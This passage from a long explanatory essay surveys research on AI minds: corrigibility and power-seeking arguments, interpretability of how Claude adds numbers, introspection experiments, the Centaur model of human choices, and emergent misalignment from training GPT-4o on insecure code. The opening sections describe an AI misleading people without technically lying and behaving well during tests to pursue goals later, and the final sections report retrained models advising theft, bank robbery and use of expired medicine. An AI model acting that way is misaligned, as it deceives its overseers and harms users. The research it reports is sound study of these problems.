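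A powerful search could still defeat such rules. Suppose an AI's rules wrongly allow one dangerous plan in 1,000. If it considers ten dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

If it considers 10,000, the chance is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the AI may choose that plan if it serves the AI's goal better than the safe ones do. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to mislead people without technically lying. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the AI has a reason to consider dangerous plans in the first place. But Carlsmith concedes that it will have such a reason whenever people ask it to achieve something ambitious over a long period, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. He regards this as one of the main unsolved problems for corrigible AI.

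A jump in capability could also break the analogy with image classifiers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to make these two changes one at a time. They could increase an AI's capability while it has no opportunity to seize power, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more freedom. This is sensible, but it works only if developers move carefully and the AI does not become much more capable after the tests.

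Image classifiers also don't try to deceive the people who test them, whereas an AI with a long-term goal might behave well during testing so that it can pursue that goal later. Carlsmith is very worried about this. His reply therefore refutes the claim that strange motives guarantee catastrophe, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Evolution or childhood?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training mainly to natural selection. In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued that we can learn more from how each person acquires values during their own life. They call their account of this process shard theory.

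Pope and Turner start from the observation that genes can't directly make anyone value honesty. A newborn has no concept of honesty, and genes can't specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent it. But genes can set up simple rewards, such as one for sugar on the tongue. A reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so a baby who gets juice after reaching for a carton becomes more likely to reach for the next carton it sees. Over the years, a person builds up many such influences on their decisions, some concerning juice and others friends or fairness. Each is active only in some situations. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

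On this view, people are evidence that simple rewards can produce a mind that cares about other people and not just about the rewards. CoinRun fits part of the account, because the agent learned the habit that its reward had strengthened and showed no sign of caring about the reward itself. But that habit was not what its developers wanted, so the theory does not guarantee that an AI's values will be good. It suggests that we might learn to predict those values by studying how rewards shape values in people.

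Byrnes also treats human values as the product of learning from rewards, but he doesn't think shard theory explains why people are seldom ruthless. He thinks simple rewards for things like sugar would not be enough to prevent ruthlessness without Approval Reward and similar social drives. We can't easily settle this by studying more people. If the genetic argument is right, nearly everyone has the same basic reward circuitry, so we can learn from billions of childhoods how different upbringings affect one kind of learner, but much less about a learner with different rewards.

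Language models also learn in a different order from children, who receive rewards long before they have a concept of honesty. A model learns the concept from text before anyone rewards it for being honest. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make it their goal. Carlsmith thinks learning the concepts first makes it more likely that human concepts will shape an AI's motives, though the ChatGPT conversations with deluded users suggest that they may not.

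## Addition in a language model: human explanations of non-human methods

A language model can learn from text what honesty is without becoming honest, and it can learn how people add but use a different method itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59.

Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Claude instead ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which gave "near 92". The other used only the last digits. Like many people, the model had memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, so the answer had to end in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

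Neither process carries a 1. The estimate makes carrying unnecessary, as long as it is within 5 of the right answer. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the two processes again. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add through many small adjustments that made its predictions more accurate. However, the researchers had asked for the sum in one word. A model that wrote out its working could carry digits on the page, and an explanation that mentioned carrying the 1 might then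 be accurate.

### How researchers trace a calculation

In a transformer, attention layers bring in information, and the layers between them process it. A single neuron in these layers usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the processing layers. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The substitute has 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6.

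The researchers then run a prompt and record how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer. They discard the weak influences, group features with similar roles, and draw a diagram of the rest. The diagram describes the substitute, so they test it on the original model by suppressing or swapping some of the features and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the diagram.

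One such test used a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The method misses a lot. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers fill the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention layers' behaviour from the original, so the diagram shows which information arrived but not why those layers selected it. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. The trace of 36 + 59 is good evidence that the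 two processes exist, but Claude may add in other ways at the same time.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more geometrical account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models with public weights on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98% right, and the other two got about 80%.

These models represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position on it. Others repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers. The models add by rotation, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a is at an angle of 360a/T degrees, so adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b.

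| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 numbers | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 numbers | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful even though the last one seems to make them unnecessary. On the last circle, 94, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would give the wrong answer. Neighbouring digits on the circle of 10 are 36 degrees apart.

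A network has no dial to turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a small network that learned only clock-style arithmetic can get the same result by multiplication, using formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To check that the larger models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of them, GPT-J, an addition problem and replaced its representation of the first number with another number's position on the helix. The output shifted towards the new answer 86% as much as when they copied over the other number's whole representation. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, so the helix leaves out something that matters for multiplication.

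The coarse and fine circles do roughly the same jobs as Claude's estimate and its last-digit process, so the two accounts may describe similar methods in different terms. But the accounts come from different models, and researchers disagree about which method is typical. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a dispute over whether models follow a general algorithm, such as rotation, or rely on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models solve addition problems digit by digit. Claude's rule for 6 and 9 is narrow, but the model also used it for journal volumes and tables of astronomical measurements. Whichever account is right, addition is, like chess, a case of multiple realizability.

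### Do people know how they add?

People don't always carry the 1 either. Someone adding 36 and 59 might round 59 up to 60, get 96 and take away 1. Or they might notice that the total is a bit under 100 and must end in 5, which is close to what Claude does. So people also combine estimates with remembered facts. The clearer difference is that a person would usually take these steps one after another and could list them afterwards.

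But people are often wrong about why they did something, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 paper. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, and instead give whatever explanation seems plausible, which tends to be the one an onlooker would give.

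Claude's explanation fits this description, since carrying the 1 is a plausible account of how someone would add 36 and 59. So a false explanation alone is not a sign of an alien mind. People get their theories about arithmetic from other people, most of whom learned it in the same way, so their usual explanation is often right. The model learned that explanation from the same people but adds by a different method, so the explanation is wrong in its case.

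Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about what they are thinking, even if they don't know why they think it. The chess players who thought aloud for de Groot could name the moves they were considering. A language model may or may not have even this much access to its own processing, and one wrong explanation of how it added two numbers isn't enough to tell.

### Planting a concept in a network

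A model's reports about itself are hard to check without knowing what is going on inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first released by Anthropic in October 2025) addresses this by adding a pattern for a known concept to the model's internal activity. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected anything. An answer counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Without the first requirement, a model would have passed if the pattern had merely pushed it towards writing "bread".

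With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted pattern, it never reported one. The patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain its successes. In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

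Another experiment is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. When asked, the model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity just before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activity when it judges whether it intended a word, so false evidence there can mislead it.

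Researchers have since found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected planted concepts in 10.8% of trials at a fairly weak setting, with no false alarms. The rate rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, when the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests. They suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. But post-training also seems to produce the ability. The base model reported a planted concept in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

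Language models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detect that something is wrong but then guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting the injection itself. They added trials in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the model's internal activity, pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often mistook these for injections. The models seem to detect that something is unusual but not whether someone has tampered with them.

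Models score higher when asked to locate the disturbance. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten positions in a text. Three small models named the right position in 44–66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The scores were this high partly because the researchers kept the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. They found that one group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a disturbance and another influenced which position it named.

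In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences as the base model OLMo 3 32B read them. The finished model identified the disturbed sentence 89.6% of the time. But early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple probe could already find it with 98.3% accuracy. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random settings. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can score well by learning to report it, without any general ability to inspect its own processing.

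Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a system that represents its own states as its own, and point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold. Zou and colleagues call detecting an internal change introspective if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it. On either definition, detecting a foreign pattern is very different from describing a normal calculation, and none of these experiments shows that a model could have reported how it added 36 and 59.

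*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, suggests why such a report might be difficult. It identifies a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. When researchers suppress this set, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. The paper compares the set to the mental activity that people can consciously access. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also see several close similarities. If the features that add numbers lie outside the reportable set, Claude would have had to guess how it got 95, much as the shoppers guessed about the stockings.

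### When a human exam works for a machine

A pupil who can explain carrying can usually add, so a teacher doesn't need to set hundreds of sums to check. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when this shortcut is valid for a language model.

They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly, write bad ones and misjudge other people's, so a single question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a "keystone" if only a person with the right concept can answer all of them correctly. In symbols, if f* is the correct interpretation and H contains every interpretation that people have, then for every f in H,

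if f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*

A machine may interpret a concept in a way no human would. A model might define a haiku correctly and still miscount syllables, because it reads text in chunks that don't correspond to them. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend, for a model that correctly answers every question that would show understanding in a human but gets other questions about the concept wrong.

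They conclude that an exam is valid for machines if machines and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A machine could misunderstand a concept in ways no person does, and the exam would still be valid if all those misunderstandings led to wrong answers on it.

To measure how often models fail in this way, the researchers tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was still 0.55 on average at recognising examples, 0.40 at producing new ones and 0.40 at editing existing ones. The first rate is scaled so that random guessing scores 1, which means the models misjudged about 28% of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a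 poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme.

A second test needed no human graders. Each model answered an exam question, wrote related questions, produced answers intended to be right or slightly wrong, and later graded them. The reported failure rate was 0.62, again on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But a disagreement may come from a careless slip or a failure to write a suitably wrong answer rather than from a misunderstanding.

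The main weakness is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the GPT-4o case is convincing. But plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's story, and some of the questions required this kind of judgment about Reddit posts. Without a human score, we can't tell how much of the failure rate is peculiar to machines. The researchers did address the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test. When they also required several correct uses of the concept, passing predicted later success only slightly better than the definition alone.

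All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they fail. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. A high score predicts that a model will do well on similar questions, but predicting that it can do the job the exam qualifies people for requires separate evidence.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, show one way to examine how a score was achieved. In their study, 251 people and several language models played games that reward guessing what an opponent will do. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5, released in 2025, earned about as much as people in this game, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.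 The conditions were not quite equal, since people had at most four seconds for each choice and GPT-5 can reason before it answers.

The researchers also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the players' choices. In the inspection game, the strategy that best fitted people's choices accounts for how the opponent will react to one's own moves. Scores alone could have been misleading. When the researchers told an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less than half the time.

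## Centaur and Psych-201: how well language models predict human choices

Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models to people's choices in games. This is an old method in psychology, and researchers usually build a separate model for each kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many tasks with a single model, Centaur. They built it by further training a language model to predict what participants in psychology experiments will do next. Its predictions are good, but critics deny that this makes it a model of how people think.

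### Training on ten million choices

The training data, called Psych-101, contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Many of the experiments study how people learn from rewards. In a common type, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has to find out which one pays better.

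Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with public weights. The researchers left its 70 billion weights unchanged and trained additional weights equal to 0.15% of that number. They trained these only to predict people's responses, which took about five days on one processor.

To score a prediction, they took the probability p that the model had given to the person's actual choice and calculated

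score = −ln p

Lower scores are better. If the model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.22. A model that gives each of two options 0.5 always scores 0.69, and one that gives the actual choice only 0.1 scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

Centaur trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data. One was a familiar task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and another had three slot machines where the most similar training task had two. A third used logic problems based on a law school entrance test, although Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning tasks.

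| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Psychologists' own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice people actually made, compared with 0.56 for Llama. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

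The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Psychologists usually fit their models to each participant, but here each model used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to the participant's earlier choices. The psychologists' model scored 0.98 on the task with three slot machines, barely better than the 1.10 for guessing, because the researchers had fitted it to the task with two machines. Llama is the fairer comparison for the new tasks, and Centaur beat it on all of them.

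### The match to brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a learning task. For each brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a person's brain activity from the network's, then tested it on scans they had left out of the fitting. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared, although they had not trained Centaur on brain data.

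In a second test, five people had each read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny. It was barely significant when the researchers combined all the layers (p = 0.045) and not significant in any single layer.

The first result suggests that Centaur's training made task-relevant information easier to find in the network. This is weaker than evidence that the network and the brain share a mechanism, because both could represent whether the last choice was rewarded but use that information differently. The probes of AlphaZero's network had the same limitation.

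### Does Centaur pay attention to the task?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict many of them without knowing what the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. In some tasks, it beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task.

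Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur mostly did not follow the order and again beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

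The last test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the participants never received the order about J. The rest of the transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. Deleting the instructions also left a lot of information in the transcript. In one task, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the transcript still described each tree and the points it earned. The test with only the choices is the most convincing of the three, and even there Centaur did significantly worse than with the full text.

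A larger study has since removed the information more carefully. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered versions of 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (guessing score − score with altered text) / (guessing score − score with full text)

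For example, guessing between two options scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.493 with the full text and 0.525 without the instructions, R is 0.168/0.200, or 0.84.

That was the average result without instructions. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what people had seen and what they had won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26, so on average the sequence of choices alone was not enough to predict better than guessing.

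The models had never seen such vague text in training, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. A second test avoids this problem by changing only the order of earlier trials. In a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling it barely changed the predictions. Shuffling did affect the predictions in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. These results come from smaller models related to Centaur, but they make it unlikely that such models mostly ignore the task.

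### Letting Centaur choose for itself

In the tests so far, the model saw a person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this can make a poor model look good. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often for the first 50 rounds and the second for the rest. The participant notices after a few rounds and switches once, in round 55. A rule that always predicts the participant's previous choice will get 98 of the last 99 choices right. But a simulated player that follows the rule, repeating its own previous choice, will never switch.

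Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play using its own earlier choices as input. It adapted only weakly when the machines swapped, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur but adapted more clearly when it played. This comparison used artificial data from a standard learning model, so it doesn't directly show how far Centaur was from real people.

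In the "horizon task", people get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices try the less familiar machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data from this task and found that Centaur did not show the effect. The Nature paper, however, had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do and earned a similar reward (54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people). The two teams used different measures of exploration, and different sequences of choices can earn similar rewards, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

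Centaur also did worse than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The player has to work out a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to the old rule after a change more often than people did, and more often abandoned the right one.

### A memory for 256 digits

People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits. Centaur recalled up to 256 when Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested it, according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In a reaction-time test, it gave reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes the memory result to the model's context window, where everything stays available without the decay and interference that affect human memory.

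This is the most direct evidence against a shared architecture, because Centaur lacks one of the best-known human limits. It could still predict that a participant will forget something, because it was trained on transcripts of people forgetting. Similarly, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted well how long people took to make it, although Centaur itself doesn't take longer over hard choices as people do.

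In their comment *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that a successful prediction is not an explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that its creators first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and toned this down before publication. The published version calls it a step towards a unified theory.

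Even so, a model that doesn't work like a person can help researchers find out how people work. In one example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. An AI system proposed that people had counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's explanations, but Centaur correctly predicted some choices that the rule missed. In those cases, people preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations. The new rule fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

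Oh and Gobet recommend using a model like Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory leaves unexplained. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, however, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training.

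### Psych-201 and the cost of becoming an assistant

Most people use language models as assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well these assistant models predict human choices compared with base models. To do this, they collected Psych-201, which contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

In one of its experiments, participants decide whether items such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" are English words. In the paper's transcript, the participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane". A good model of people has to allow for the chance that someone will make this mistake, even though a good assistant should know that "seaplane" is a word.

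The researchers tested three families of models with public weights: Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They compared each base model with its post-trained versions and expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the average scores / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. In the Nature paper, Centaur's advantage of 0.14 over Llama gave a d of 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

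Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, but the effects were small. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the model trained to follow instructions was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

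Overconfidence can't fully explain why post-trained models predict human choices worse, because Binz and colleagues found that these models also named the right option less often. Overconfidence alone would worsen a model's score without changing which option it favours. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 1.23 (lower is better). Both favour A, so both would be right 60% of the time if they had to name one option.

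The largest losses were in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's habits and biases from text, and that post-training replaces some of them with correct answers. On this view, an assistant is less human-like partly because it makes fewer human mistakes. Post-training also gives the model a human-like persona, which can make it easier to talk to as if it were a person even as its choices become less human-like.

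Post-training also changes a model's prose. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same passages of human writing. One AI detector flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

The gap in predicting choices has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models improved too, so newer models seem to learn more about human behaviour from text and then lose more of it during instruction tuning. But this trend comes from one model family, and the study did not include closed models such as Claude or GPT.

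Centaur shows that the loss is not inevitable. Its training on human choices improved its predictions on Psych-201 tasks that were new to it by an average d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This result is also the closest its creators have come to answering the charge that it had only learned shortcuts. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science had asked them about Liu and Ding's results but received no answer before publication. Better predictions on new tasks are evidence against simple memorisation, but they don't answer Bowers's objection, because a model could generalise well and still remember 256 digits.

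### Which people do the models resemble?

An average over many participants can hide large differences between groups. Mohammad Atari and colleagues raised this problem for language models in *Which Humans?* (2023). They gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The model's answers were less similar to those of people in countries culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 between cultural distance and similarity.

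The model also preferred to group things by kind rather than by how they relate to each other, as Westerners tend to. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, a person might pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other.

Yan Tao and colleagues found a similar skew in 2024. The answers of five GPT models were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the later models to answer like someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's average in 71–81% of cases. All these models are old, so the size of the skew may have changed. The survey questions are also mainly about values, so the answers are weak evidence about whether the models share any mental processes with the people they resemble.

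Personal details were much less useful in Psych-201. Binz and colleagues added each participant's details, such as age, gender, nationality and education, to the text as a short interview. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. Even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, including the participant's age hardly helped.

The two results are compatible. If 70% of people in one country and 50% in another would accept a bet, knowing someone's country helps to predict the national average but leaves a lot of doubt about what that person would choose. The models in Psych-201 also had the participant's earlier choices as input, which may already have contained most of the information the personal details could add.

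Centaur's creators acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards WEIRD participants, a bias Henrich and colleagues identified in psychology as a whole. A model trained on it may therefore predict that people everywhere behave as Western participants do. Psych-201 is more varied and includes a study of learning from rewards in 11 countries. It also records participants' nationalities, so researchers could score a model separately for each country, but the 2026 paper reports its results by type of experiment.

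## Training on insecure code: when it helps to reason about an AI as a person

Post-training made language models slightly worse at predicting people's choices in Psych-201, but it gives a model a consistent character for users to talk to. We can most easily understand some of the strangest effects of post-training by asking what kind of person would give the answers in the training data.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The examples had nothing to do with violence, politics or life advice, yet the model then gave harmful answers on many subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical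 figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

Betley's team also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a cybersecurity class. The second control is more informative because it shows that the reason for writing the insecure code made the difference. The model still learned to write such code, so the code alone can't explain the harm.

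### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that training on data other than code can have the same effect. The team trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned each time. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

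The retrained models don't give misaligned answers every time. Wang and colleagues cite a follow-up by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

To test whether the models were copying the style of a bad assistant from thousands of examples, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The resulting models became misaligned too, even though a score contains far less information than a written example. Some of their written reasoning mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This suggests that the model already had some representation of a bad character and that the reward only had to make the model more likely to act like it.

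The researchers then looked for that character inside GPT-4o, using a method related to the one for tracing addition in Claude. They split the network's activity into 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They added each of these to the original model's activity and subtracted it from that of the retrained models. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the retrained models' harmful answers.

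Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm or satire. So the models may have learned that either a villain or someone who is joking might give such terrible advice.

The damage was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model's usual character was probably still available after the harmful training, and both the harmful and the corrective training changed which character the model used. If the harmful training had erased the usual character, a few examples about an unrelated subject would have been unlikely to restore it.

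Models may learn the bad character from human writing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with public weights. Adding a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in models that had been behaving well. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to such features, they found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, although a text that matches a feature did not necessarily create it.

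### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They stress that others proposed the main idea first. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many personas because predicting what someone will say requires some idea of what that person believes and wants. Post-training then refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant.

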